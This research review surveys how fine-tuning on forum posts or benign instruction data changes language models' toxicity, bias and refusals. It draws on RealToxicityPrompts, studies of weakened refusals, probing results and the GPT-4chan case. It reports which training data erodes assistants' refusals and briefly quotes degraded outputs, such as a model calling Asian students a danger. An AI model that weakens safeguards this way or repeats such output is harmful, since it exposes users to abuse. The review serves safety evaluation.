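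Expected maximum toxicity also depends on the number of tries. With no prompt, GPT-2's most toxic text scores 0.44 on average in 25 tries and 0.65 in 100, so figures from studies that used different numbers of tries aren't comparable. The measures suit a forum bot reasonably well, because one vicious reply can drive a member away even if the other 24 are friendly. But a prompt adds the same amount to the toxicity probability whether one or all of its 25 texts are toxic.

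### Errors in the scores

Perspective API tends to overrate the toxicity of text that is in dialect or mentions minority identities, which affects both measures. In their data, Gehman and colleagues found a weak correlation between a text's toxicity score and the likelihood that it was in African American English. The correlation was 0.16 for the prompts and between 0.12 and 0.15 for unprompted text from three of the models.

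Comparing a model's toxicity before and after fine-tuning doesn't cancel out the classifier's mistakes if fine-tuning changes what the model writes about. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless replies that mention gay people and 1% of other harmless replies. A model writes 1,000 harmless replies before fine-tuning on a gay community's forum and 1,000 after. Gay people are mentioned in 20 of the first batch and 200 of the second, so the classifier flags about 12 replies in the first and 28 in the second. In a sample of 25 replies, the probability that at least one is flagged rises from about 26% to 51%, although none of them is abusive.

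The errors can also exaggerate an improvement. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) tested several methods of making a model less toxic. All of them made the model disproportionately worse at predicting harmless tweets that were in African American English or contained words such as "gay" and "Muslim". Some of the fall in toxicity may come from the model becoming worse at writing about these groups. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found that human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained after strong measures against toxicity.

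*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, describes other weaknesses of the classifier. It often labels replies that argue against hatred as hateful, and it misses hatred that relies on background knowledge rather than rude words. Its scores are also hard to interpret. Gehman and colleagues read a score as the probability that a text is toxic, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the classifier, calibrated the scores on a set of texts of which half were toxic. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate on that set, on a forum where 2% of posts are toxic, a post with a score of 0.5 would have only a 2% chance of being toxic, and a post with a score of 0.9 would have a chance of about 16%.

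Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without announcing every update. When other researchers rescored the prompts that Gehman and colleagues had published, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. According to Hartmann and colleagues, this cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A developer who compared a base model's published score from 2020 with a new score for a fine-tuned version could therefore have mistaken a change in the classifier for a large improvement in the model.

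Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of the Perspective API, after which nobody will be able to repeat these measurements. To test whether forum training made a model more toxic, developers will have to choose another classifier and use the same version of it on the model before and after training.

### Toxic web pages and harmless prompts

Gehman and colleagues examined GPT-2's training data, WebText, and a public imitation of it called OpenWebText. Each contains about eight million pages linked from Reddit. Perspective API rated 4.3% of WebText (roughly 340,000 documents) and 2.1% of OpenWebText as toxic. WebText had the higher rate even though OpenAI had excluded links posted in a list of offensive Reddit communities. Members of r/The_Donald had shared at least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents, and members of r/WhiteRights, which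 Reddit banned, had shared 4,000. In OpenWebText, news sites with poor reliability ratings tended to have a larger share of toxic documents.

Language models can also learn toxic language from books. GPT-1, an earlier OpenAI model, was trained on books, and Perspective API rated 9.1% of a sample of sentences from those books as toxic, including insults that characters in novels shout at each other. GPT-1 was the most toxic of the models that Gehman and colleagues tested.

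The researchers tested the models with RealToxicityPrompts, which they built from 100,000 sentences in OpenWebText, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 of these prompts were toxic and 77,000 were not. The table gives the toxicity probability over 25 tries. CTRL writes in a different style depending on a code at the start of the prompt, and the researchers counted its two styles as separate models.

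| Model | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, web style | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 44% | 82% |

If every prompt had the same risk, a toxicity probability of 48% would correspond to a rate of only 2.6% per text. If the risk varied between prompts, the average rate would be higher.

More than a third of the harmless prompts must be the openings of toxic sentences, because half of the original sentences scored 0.5 or more as a whole but only about 22,000 of the prompts did. Some end just before an obvious insult, as in "So, I'm starting to think she's full". Results from these prompts are good evidence that base models can produce abuse without an abusive prompt, but they overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

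The Wikipedia version of CTRL is the most interesting comparison for a model fine-tuned on a polite forum. Gehman and colleagues at one point describe it as trained only on Wikipedia, but it is the same model as the web version and was also trained on web pages and books. Without a prompt, its output in the Wikipedia style was much less toxic than any of the others. With half a web sentence as a prompt, the difference nearly disappeared. A model that has learned a forum's polite style might likewise write politely until someone prompts it with a sentence that sounds like the rest of the web.

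### Training GPT-2 on polite documents

To see whether further training could remove the toxicity, Gehman and colleagues continued pretraining the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights. They trained one copy on about 150,000 documents from the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText, and another on the same number from the most toxic 2%. Each copy went through its documents three times. The table gives the toxicity probability over 25 tries, with expected maximum toxicity in brackets.

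| Prompt | Original GPT-2 | After non-toxic documents | After toxic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% (0.44) | 9% (0.30) | 93% (0.80) |
| Harmless | 48% (0.51) | 23% (0.37) | 77% (0.69) |
| Toxic | 88% (0.75) | 59% (0.57) | 96% (0.85) |

The new documents had a large effect, though they numbered only about 2% of those GPT-2 had seen in pretraining. Both copies predicted ordinary web text almost as well as before, so the polite copy had not simply become a worse model. The choice of documents also mattered more than the extra training. The researchers trained another copy on randomly chosen documents, each labeled toxic or non-toxic. When they asked this copy for non-toxic text, its toxicity probability on harmless prompts fell only to 44%.

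Further training on polite documents reduced GPT-2's toxicity by the largest proportion when it wrote without a prompt. Converted to rates per text with the formula above, toxicity fell by about three quarters without a prompt, from 1.6% to 0.4%, and by about 60% with harmless prompts, from 2.6% to 1.0%. Polite documents contain few contexts like those in the prompts, so training on them may have changed what GPT-2 usually writes about more than how it continues a hostile sentence.

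Perspective API both selected the documents and graded the results, which probably makes the method look more effective than it is. If it wrongly rated a harmless phrase as toxic, the documents selected as non-toxic would contain that phrase less often, the model would learn to use it less, and the toxicity score would improve.

### Can a model forget toxic text?

GPT-2 still produced toxic text after further training on non-toxic text, so Gehman and colleagues ask whether a language model can ever fully "forget" the toxicity in its pretraining data. They suggest that GPT-2 may have memorised some of it, or that toxic examples stand out during training and are therefore harder to unlearn. Lee and colleagues later found that toxic directions remain in a model's weights after further training, which fits the idea that such training hides toxicity without deleting it. However, they trained their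 model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts rather than on non-toxic text alone.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't assume that GPT-2 retains abusive text especially well, is that training on polite text does little to reduce the probability of words that were already improbable in that text. GPT-2 would learn more from contexts where an insult was likely and the writer chose a civil word instead, but the least toxic 2% of the web probably contains few such contexts.

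Some of the remaining toxicity may be classifier error. The toxicity probability of 23% on harmless prompts corresponds to about 1% of texts, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless text in a hundred could account for nearly all of it. Gehman and colleagues compared the classifier's scores with their own judgements and found 88% agreement on 100 human-written documents but 80% on 100 texts by GPT-2. Still, classifier errors can't easily explain the worst cases. For 327 prompts, every model and every detoxification method produced at least one text with a toxicity score of 0.9.

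The experiment also lacks a comparison with a GPT-2 pretrained only on clean text, which would show how much toxicity a model produces without having trained on toxic text. The results do suggest that fine-tuning on a polite forum would remove only part of GPT-2's toxicity. The training documents came from the least toxic 2% of the web and had an average toxicity score of 0.02, which few forums could match. After three passes through 150,000 of them, GPT-2 still had more than a third of its original toxicity on harmless prompts.

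### Assistants fine-tuned on harmless data

Post-training usually makes a model much less toxic. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B tended to answer offensive prompts with offensive text, while their instruction-tuned versions did this much less often.

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested how easily this improvement disappears. They used LoRA to train six small assistants made by Google, Meta and Microsoft for one pass over Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions and answers from the company Databricks. Dolly covers tasks such as answering questions and summarising text, and Databricks did not deliberately include anything toxic in it.

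The researchers then gave every model 2,400 prompts. They picked 1,000 at random from RealToxicityPrompts and another 1,000 for their high toxicity, and added 400 about race, gender, age and religion. Each model wrote only its most probable answer, so the table shows rates per text, not the worst of 25 tries. Microsoft has not released the base models for Phi.

| Model | Base model | Assistant | Assistant after Dolly |
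|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not available | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not available | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Five of the six assistants became clearly more toxic, while any change in Llama-2 was small enough to be explained by chance. Toxicity increased most in the Gemma models, which had started out least toxic. Gemma-2-2B went from about 14 toxic answers to about 144. The study's classifier is meant to detect abuse aimed at groups, so unlike Perspective API, it should mostly ignore ordinary rudeness. The results for individual groups are much less certain. For example, the share of Gemma-2-2B's answers to prompts about religion that were toxic rose from 1% to 10%, but there were only 100 such prompts.

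Hawkins and colleagues also tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published online. A version of Gemma-2B for customer support had a toxicity rate of 2.4%, up from the original's 1.1%. The rate was 5.5% for a version of Llama-3.1 adapted to Chinese and 4.0% for one adapted to German, neither reliably different from the original's 4.1%. None of the published models came with a safety evaluation, so users could learn of such changes only by running their own tests.

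Another test used harmless questions but replaced human answers with AI-written ones. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-7B and Mixtral, a larger model from Mistral, answer 52,000 questions from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The researchers then fine-tuned three models on each set of answers. The table gives the toxicity probability over 25 tries on 300 very toxic prompts.

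| Model | Before | After Llama-2-7B's answers | After Mixtral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80% | 69% | 89% |
| Llama-2-13B | 72% | 92% | 93% |
| Mixtral | 70% | 99% | 81% |

Toxicity rose in five of the six cases and fell only when Llama-2-7B was trained on its own answers. Mixtral's toxicity rose much less when it was trained on its own answers than when it was trained on Llama's. The scores for stereotypes mostly moved in the opposite direction. Mixtral's overall bias on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering fell the most after training on Llama's answers, which also raised its toxicity the most. Developers can't assume from a good result on one of these measures that a model is safe on the other.

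### Different results from the same training

Many of these figures come from a single training run, which can be misleading. The random seed determines things like the order of the training examples, and two runs that differ only in their seed can produce noticeably different models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation by fine-tuning two small assistants, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and Alpaca, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They tested the resulting models with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests that a safe assistant should refuse, such as requests to write insults or a death threat.

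Fine-tuning made the assistants comply with many more of these requests in every case, but the rate varied between copies of the same model. After four passes over Dolly, one copy of Llama complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%, a gap of about 40 requests. A single copy could also answer the same request differently. One refused to insult Asian students, then called them a danger to the nation when asked again.

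The spread between seeds can be even larger. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 138 fine-tuned versions of eight newer chat models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Among versions that differed only in their seed, the share of harmful requests they complied with typically differed by 5 percentage points, and in one case by 26. If a developer trains a forum bot once and finds it a few points more toxic than the original model, the difference may be due only to the seed.

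Fraser and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning itself causes the damage. They had Llama write its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then trained it on those answers. This did far less harm than training on the original answers, and one pass over the self-written Dolly answers even made the model slightly safer. Shimabucoro and colleagues likewise saw smaller changes when models learned from their own answers. The effect seems to depend on how far the new text is from what the assistant would have written itself. Forum replies usually differ a lot from an assistant's style, even when they are friendly.

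GPT-4o-mini, the only commercial model in the study, did not follow this pattern. It complied with fewer harmful requests after the researchers fine-tuned it through OpenAI's website. They suspect OpenAI had added safeguards to its fine-tuning service. Someone who trains a downloaded model on their own computer has no such safeguards unless they add them.

### Old toxicity or weaker refusals?

An assistant that becomes more toxic after harmless training may be reverting to its base model's way of writing. It may also still write politely by default but be less likely to refuse abusive requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) mentions a theory of each kind. The first is the elasticity proposed by Ji and colleagues, which would pull a model back towards pretraining. The second is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal begins.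 If the old toxicity resurfaces, it should appear even in answers to harmless requests, and its rate should approach the base model's. If only refusals weaken, most of the new abuse should be in answers to requests the assistant used to decline.

The study by Cao and colleagues is the best evidence that further training can weaken refusals. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests, such as a request for instructions on robbing a bank. After LoRA training on 1,600 general instruction examples or programming tasks, it complied with 34% to 59%. After training on maths problems or medical exam questions, it complied with 1.4% or less. Forum replies are open-ended, like the general instruction data, so they seem more likely than maths problems to weaken refusals, but the study did not test them.

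To find out whether the models had forgotten which requests were harmful, Cao and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. They trained the probes on each original assistant and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. For each version they calculated

d′ = (average score of harmful requests − average score of harmless requests) / spread of the scores

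where the spread is the pooled standard deviation, and divided the result by the original assistant's d′. A ratio of 1 means that the probe separates the two sorts of request as well as before.

At the last token of the user's request, the ratio was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, even in one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, the typical ratio was 0.87 in versions that still refused about as often as before, but 0.38 in those whose compliance had risen by at least ten points. The ratio at this token was lower in versions whose compliance had risen more, with a correlation of −0.87.

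So the fine-tuned models still represented harmful requests as harmful, but this had less influence on their state just before they answered. The separation between harmful and harmless requests, measured at the request, was somewhat weaker on requests from new sources, with a typical ratio of 0.84 in the versions that refused less. A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The result doesn't rule out a return to the base model's behaviour, because base models can also distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without refusing the harmful ones.

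Compliance and toxicity don't always rise together. In Fraser and colleagues' study, the fine-tuned Llama complied with far more requests for hate speech, but the toxicity of its answers changed little. When a user asked for insults to use on a relative, it gave a bland remark about the economy. Mistral's answers did become more toxic as training went on. The toxicity scores cover only answers that complied, so the rise can't come directly from counting fewer refusals. But a model that refuses less also answers nastier requests, which could raise the average by itself. Perspective API's scores can also mislead. When Llama refused to insult Asian students and told the user to be ashamed, the refusal scored 0.548, enough to count as toxic.

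Hawkins and colleagues' results are harder to explain by weaker refusals alone. They tested a published version of Gemma-2-2B that had been altered to refuse less. It gave toxic answers 0.8% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the original, whereas training on Dolly raised the rate to 6.0%. The comparison involves only one poorly documented model, and the alteration may not have worked well. But training on Dolly also raised the rate on the random prompts, most of which are harmless half-sentences, from 0.2% to 1.4%, close to the base model's 1.5%.

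That match suggests a return to pretrained behaviour, but not all the other models follow the same pattern. Hawkins and colleagues note that if fine-tuning undoes safety training, each model should move towards the rate of its own base model. If the models are instead learning from the new data, they should all end up at a similar rate. Over the full set of prompts, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2-2B finished within 0.6 points of their base models, but Gemma-2B finished 3.8 points above its base model and Llama-2 3.4 points below. All six models finished between 5.8% and 8.8% after Dolly, having started between 0.6% and 6.3%, which fits learning from the new data a little better. Base models were available for only four of the six, so the comparison can't establish which explanation is right.

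A pruning experiment further supports the idea that the harmful behaviour was already there. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compares ordinary assistants with pruned copies, from which the researchers removed weights to disable harmful output. They then fine-tuned both on Dolly and scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.30 without pruning and 0.04 with it. For two sizes of Qwen2.5, pruning reduced the score from 0.20 to 0.08 and from 0.22 to 0.15.

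The harmful answers apparently depended on something the models had learned before they saw Dolly, since removing weights beforehand should have made little difference if Dolly had taught them to be harmful. Pretraining is the most likely source, because developers don't train their assistants to write such answers. Fine-tuning could have exposed what the models learned there either by weakening their refusals or by moving them back towards the base model. Pruning was less effective in the largest model, which remained mostly as harmful as before.

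## Language models trained on forum posts: what was measured

A few researchers and hobbyists have trained text generators on real forum posts and examined the results. Training on a forum's posts can clearly change a model's biases, and sometimes reverses them. It is much harder to tell what the model kept from pretraining, because most of these projects used a single base model, trained it once per forum, and never tested it on subjects the forum's users don't discuss.

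### Six communities and one base model

In the most useful of these experiments, Wald and Pfahler fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model built like one of the smaller GPT-3 versions, on six datasets of forum posts. Four of the datasets came from Reddit. WallStreetBets is a community that discusses stock trading, and the Cryptocurrency set combines several cryptocurrency communities. The COVID set contains posts from anywhere on Reddit that mention the disease, and NoNewNormal was a community opposed to pandemic restrictions, which Reddit later banned. The other two came from ChristianChat, a Christian forum, and Ummah, a Muslim one.

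Each dataset contained 1.5 to 2.8 million pairs of posts and comments, and each copy of the model trained for two passes over its dataset. Copies that trained for longer tended to write only about the community's favourite subjects, regardless of the prompt.

The researchers made 266 prompts by filling in six templates, such as "What do you think about XYZ?", with words for 15 social groups. Each model wrote 50 replies to each prompt, or 13,300 in total, and the program VADER scored the sentiment of every reply from −1 to 1. The original GPT-Neo answered the same prompts.

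The table shows the gaps between groups, calculated from the averages in the paper. A positive number means the model wrote more positively about the group named first. In GPT-Neo, for example, the average was 0.427 for rich people and 0.007 for poor people, a gap of 0.420. The last column is the average for all 15 groups.

| Model | Rich – poor | Christian – Muslim | Christian – Jewish | Asian – Black | All groups |
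|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (base) | 0.420 | 0.130 | 0.064 | 0.162 | 0.245 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.086 | 0.038 | −0.031 | 0.035 | 0.209 |
| WallStreetBets | 0.175 | 0.007 | −0.137 | 0.064 | −0.003 |
| COVID | 0.265 | 0.025 | 0.027 | 0.116 | 0.010 |
| NoNewNormal | 0.174 | 0.137 | 0.147 | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| Ummah | 0.115 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.080 | 0.148 |
| ChristianChat | 0.129 | 0.236 | 0.091 | 0.115 | 0.224 |

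All seven models wrote more positively about the rich than about the poor, but the gap was smaller in every forum model than in GPT-Neo. The gap in how positively they wrote about Asian and Black people followed the same pattern.

Fine-tuning on ChristianChat almost doubled the gap between Christians and Muslims, while fine-tuning on WallStreetBets nearly eliminated it. ChristianChat hardly changed the average for Christians, which went from 0.300 to 0.316, but it cut the average for Muslims from 0.170 to 0.080. WallStreetBets lowered both averages, to −0.059 for Christians and −0.066 for Muslims, leaving the model about equally negative towards both groups.

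Wald and Pfahler conclude that all seven models are biased against Muslims, Black people and homosexual people, but their averages don't quite support this. The Cryptocurrency model wrote slightly more positively about Black people than about white people, and the Ummah model scored almost the same for Muslims and Jews.

Some of the gaps are also too small to interpret. The average for Christians uses two keywords, "Christians" and "Christianity", so with six templates it covers at most 12 prompts and 600 replies. The paper gives no measure of how much individual scores vary. If their standard deviation is 0.5, which seems plausible on this scale, the margin of error on the Christian–Muslim gap is at least 0.05 either way. The gaps after fine-tuning on WallStreetBets, COVID, Ummah and Cryptocurrency are then indistinguishable from zero. The increase of 0.106 after fine-tuning on ChristianChat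 exceeds its margin of at least 0.07, but not by much.

### Why a shared direction does not prove inheritance

GPT-Neo and all six models fine-tuned from it favoured the rich over the poor, so this looks like a good candidate for inherited bias. But a model trained only on the forum posts could also learn this preference if members of all six communities wrote more warmly about wealth than about poverty. Wald and Pfahler did not score the sentiment of the posts, so we can't check whether this was the case.

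The classifier could also produce the gap. As Wald and Pfahler point out, VADER treats "poor" as a negative word and "rich" as a positive one, and replies often repeat words from the prompt. If repeating "rich" raised a reply's score by 0.4, repeating "poor" lowered it by 0.4, and half of the replies repeated the word, the gap would be 0.4, nearly as large as GPT-Neo's, even if the model expressed no opinion about either group. The same classifier scored all seven models, so this kind of error would shift the gap in the same direction for all of them.

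Nor does a smaller gap prove that the forum weakened the base model's prejudice. If a share s of the replies deal with the group in the prompt, and the rest are equally positive or negative whichever group it names, then

observed gap = s × gap among the replies that deal with the group

The WallStreetBets model's gap between rich and poor is 0.42 times GPT-Neo's. If all of GPT-Neo's replies dealt with the group but only 42% of the WallStreetBets model's did, the original preference could be unchanged. This is plausible because Wald and Pfahler report that nearly every text from the WallStreetBets model contained abusive language or was about banning somebody from Reddit.

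Such dilution can shrink a gap but can't reverse it. GPT-Neo favoured Christians over Jews by 0.064, while the WallStreetBets model favoured Jews by 0.137, so the forum posts must have added something, unless the reversal was a fluke of one training run. It isn't clear that they added friendliness, because on Detoxify's separate score for attacks on people's identity, the highest average for any of the three religions came from this model's replies about Jewish people. Sentiment scores miss a good deal of contempt. VADER gave a clearly positive score of 0.649 to a reply from the WallStreetBets model that called women stupid and used a slur.

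NoNewNormal's gap between Christians and Muslims, 0.137, is almost the same as GPT-Neo's 0.130. With only one base model, it is unclear whether the training left GPT-Neo's preference unchanged or replaced it with the forum members' own preference of about the same size. Telling these apart would require training a second base model on the same posts, as in the swap experiments described earlier. Wald and Pfahler argue that the differences between the six models must come from the datasets, because nothing else differed. That is reasonable for the large differences, but the small ones could also come from random variation between training runs, and they trained only one model per forum.

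The Ummah model may be better evidence of inheritance. It wrote slightly more positively about Christians (0.174) than about Muslims (0.143), although it was fine-tuned on a Muslim forum, where it is unlikely to have learned contempt for Muslims. Bias left over from web pretraining could produce this gap, but the difference is within the margin of error. The forum's subject matter could also explain it, because members have reasons to write about wars and discrimination that affect Muslims, and such posts contain many negative words without being hostile.

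The effect of the forums is clearer in the toxicity scores. Averaged over the 15 groups, toxicity was 0.06 in GPT-Neo, 0.40 in the WallStreetBets model, 0.20 in the NoNewNormal model and 0.08 in the Ummah model. Fine-tuning on ChristianChat left the average at 0.06 but almost doubled the gap in how the model writes about two religions, so a developer who tested only for toxicity would have approved the model.

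### GPT-4chan

In June 2022, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan, a model trained on a much more hostile forum. It is a copy of the Pile-trained GPT-J, fine-tuned on posts from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous message site 4chan. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020) describes the dataset, which contains 134.5 million posts from three and a half years. That is nearly 50 times the number of training examples in Wald and Pfahler's largest set. Fine-tuning made one pass through the data.

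Kilcher then used a program to post the model's replies on /pol/ automatically. According to The Next Web, he ran ten bots at once for a day, and they wrote more than 10% of the board's posts that day. Over the whole experiment, the bots produced more than 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads. Users became suspicious partly because the bots left many empty replies. Human users also post without text, but they usually attach an image, which GPT-4chan could not do.

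Kilcher said in his video that the model captured the board's "mix of offensiveness, nihilism, trolling, and deep distrust of any information whatsoever". He warned in *GPT-4chan*, the model's documentation page, which he wrote as ykilcher, that the model was very likely to produce racism, sexism, antisemitism and other hate speech. He also reported that it did significantly better than GPT-J and GPT-3 on the truthfulness test TruthfulQA.

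GPT-4chan scored 0.225 on the multiple-choice questions, while random guessing scores 0.226, so the claim about its truthfulness is much less impressive than it sounds. GPT-J and GPT-3 did even worse than chance because the wrong answers are popular misconceptions, which models that have learned a lot from the web tend to prefer. The Gradient (2022) suggests that fine-tuning made GPT-4chan forget some of these misconceptions and answer more randomly, and that training GPT-J on random strings would have improved its score too. When GPT-4chan wrote its own answers, irrelevant ones could also raise its score, because the test counts a true but irrelevant answer as truthful.

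If that explanation is right, the score is a sign that forum training overwrote something from pretraining. On TruthfulQA, the assistants that Brach and colleagues trained on Reddit posts fell from 36.6% to about 21%. If the two studies used the same version of the test, these assistants started well above chance and GPT-4chan started below it, but both ended up near the score for guessing. Neither result means that training on forum posts made the model honest or dishonest.

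Most of the public argument was about Kilcher's conduct. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, objected that he had exposed people to discriminatory comments without their consent on a site with many underage users. Kilcher replied that nobody had shown him a concrete instance of harm. The head of Hugging Face, which hosted the model, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" (Fortune, 2022). Hugging Face restricted access and then disabled downloads, by which time people had downloaded the model over 1,400 times. In an open statement, Liang and Reich (2022) condemned the deployment but accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it. The statement had 360 signatories by 5 July 2022.

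Nobody seems to have measured how toxic GPT-4chan was compared with GPT-J. Kilcher wrote in the model's documentation that offensive output is very likely, but he gave no rate. He also reported no comparison between social groups and no test of how the model writes about subjects that rarely come up on /pol/. Training on the board surely made the model hateful, since its output was obviously different from GPT-J's usual prose. But it is unclear whether the model learned new hatreds from /pol/ or mainly came to express more often what GPT-J had already learned from the Pile.

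The documentation does describe a method that could help to answer this. Kilcher suggests detecting toxic text by comparing how probable it is under the two models. For a sentence x, let

shift(x) = log p(x | GPT-4chan) − log p(x | GPT-J)

A sentence with a high shift is one that /pol/ training made more probable. For a hostile sentence a and a neutral sentence b,

log-odds in GPT-4chan = log-odds in GPT-J + shift(a) − shift(b)

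If GPT-J gives a hostile sentence odds of 1 to 20 relative to a neutral one, and GPT-4chan gives it odds of 2 to 1, then training on /pol/ has multiplied the odds by 40. If GPT-J's odds were instead 1 to 2, the factor would be only 4, because they would already have been close to GPT-4chan's. These numbers are invented, but anyone with copies of both models could calculate the real ones for thousands of sentences about different groups. Comparing the odds before and after fine-tuning still can't show whether a base model with cleaner pretraining would have changed as much.

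### DialoGPT and partisan text

Microsoft built DialoGPT, an early chatbot model, by training GPT-2 on Reddit conversations. Barikeri and colleagues later tested it on their RedditBias dataset, which contains real Reddit comments that link a group with a stereotype about it. According to Wald and Pfahler, the method compares the probabilities a model gives to a stereotyped phrase and an inversely biased one. For example, it might compare a hostile phrase about Muslims with the same phrase about Christians.

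DialoGPT gave more probability to stereotypical phrases about religion, but for race and sexual orientation it gave more to phrases that reversed the stereotype. The second result is surprising because the model was trained on Reddit, where the test sentences came from, and might have been expected to give more probability to the stereotypes found there. Training on Reddit does not necessarily make a model more biased in every respect.

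The result doesn't show where the religious bias came from. GPT-2 had already learned from pages that Reddit users linked to, so those users' preferences influenced both stages of DialoGPT's training. Running the same test on GPT-2 would show what training on the conversations changed. Even then, the probability of a whole phrase depends partly on how common each group's name is, which could raise or lower the score.

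Wald and Pfahler also describe a 2018 study in which Henderson and colleagues trained conversational models on Twitter datasets and found about as much bias in the models as in the tweets. This is direct evidence that a model can absorb bias from social media posts. The study offers little evidence about how the influence of posts compares with that of web pretraining, which was not yet standard practice for such models.

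Models can also be trained on forum text between their initial pretraining and fine-tuning for a particular task. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They then fine-tuned the RoBERTa versions to detect hate speech. The left-leaning versions were better at recognising hate speech aimed at minorities, such as Black people, while the right-leaning versions were better at recognising hate speech aimed at white people and men.

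All these classifiers started from the same model and learned from the same labelled examples, so the partisan text is the most likely cause of the difference. Its effect persisted through the final round of fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues saw little effect from altering a classifier's base model, but Feng and colleagues retrained the whole network, as Jin and colleagues had. A moderation tool built on forum data could therefore protect some members less well than others, even if it never produces offensive text.

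### Training on votes instead of posts

Developers can train a model on a forum's votes as well as its posts. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a small Llama model on about 400,000 Reddit comments from 14,000 communities to predict which comments would succeed. A comment succeeded if its score reached at least 40% of the score of the comment it replied to. The model was right 70.8% of the time on new comments.

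This predictor then served as the reward model for training six language models from the Falcon, Llama and Pythia families. In one version of the training, the models answered prompts from an ordinary chat dataset, so they saw no Reddit posts and learned about Reddit only through the reward. In the other, they replied to real Reddit conversations. In both versions, the models wrote their own replies and received a reward for each, instead of learning to imitate what members wrote.

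This kind of training limits how far a model can move. The reward is a probability between 0 and 1, and Scott and Roberts set β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model, to 0.5. By the formula for the best possible solution, training can multiply the odds between two answers by at most

exp((1 − 0)/0.5) = e² ≈ 7.4

and it will do so only if one answer gets the highest possible reward and the other the lowest. If two comments differ in predicted success by 0.1, the factor is about 1.2. Much of what the base model preferred should therefore survive.

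The table gives each original model's average toxicity on prompts designed to provoke toxic output, and how much each version of the training changed that average.

| Model | Original toxicity | Change with chat prompts | Change with Reddit prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | 0.058 | −0.017 | +0.012 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.068 | −0.030 | +0.010 |
| Llama-8B | 0.069 | +0.001 | +0.024 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.095 | −0.034 | −0.067 |
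| Pythia-1B | 0.071 | −0.018 | −0.034 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.078 | −0.039 | −0.021 |

With chat prompts, toxicity fell in five of the six models, so Reddit's voters apparently don't reward abuse in general. With Reddit prompts, it rose in half the models (both Falcon models and Llama) and fell in the other three, all Pythia models. Scott and Roberts take the increases as evidence that direct contact with Reddit can make a model more toxic.

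The difference between model families matters more for the question of inheritance, because the same forum data and reward moved different base models in opposite directions. Falcon-1B and Pythia-1B are about the same size, but with Reddit prompts, toxicity rose by 0.012 in Falcon-1B and fell by 0.034 in Pythia-1B, a difference of 0.046. The effect of forum data evidently depends on the base model, at least with this kind of training. However, the families differ in more than their pretraining text, and each figure appears to come from one training run.

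The bias results are harder to interpret. Scott and Roberts used CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities of a stereotyped sentence and a version that contradicts the stereotype. They treat a lower score as better, and it fell in all six models with chat prompts. But five of the six models scored below zero before fine-tuning, which means they already favored the sentences that contradict stereotypes. Pythia-70M's score fell from −0.192 to −2.070. Such a strong preference for these sentences is either a bias too or a sign that training had damaged a very small model.

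Bias generally fell, but racial bias did not improve even with chat prompts. Scott and Roberts suspect that the model learned it from the reward. Removing every offensive post from a forum dataset wouldn't help with bias that comes from the votes.

The paper also reports that the Reddit reward made models less truthful in every condition, and suggests that voters prefer a popular misconception to an accurate answer. The TruthfulQA score fell in all six models with chat prompts but rose in the three Pythia models with Reddit prompts, so the effect is less consistent than the paper claims.

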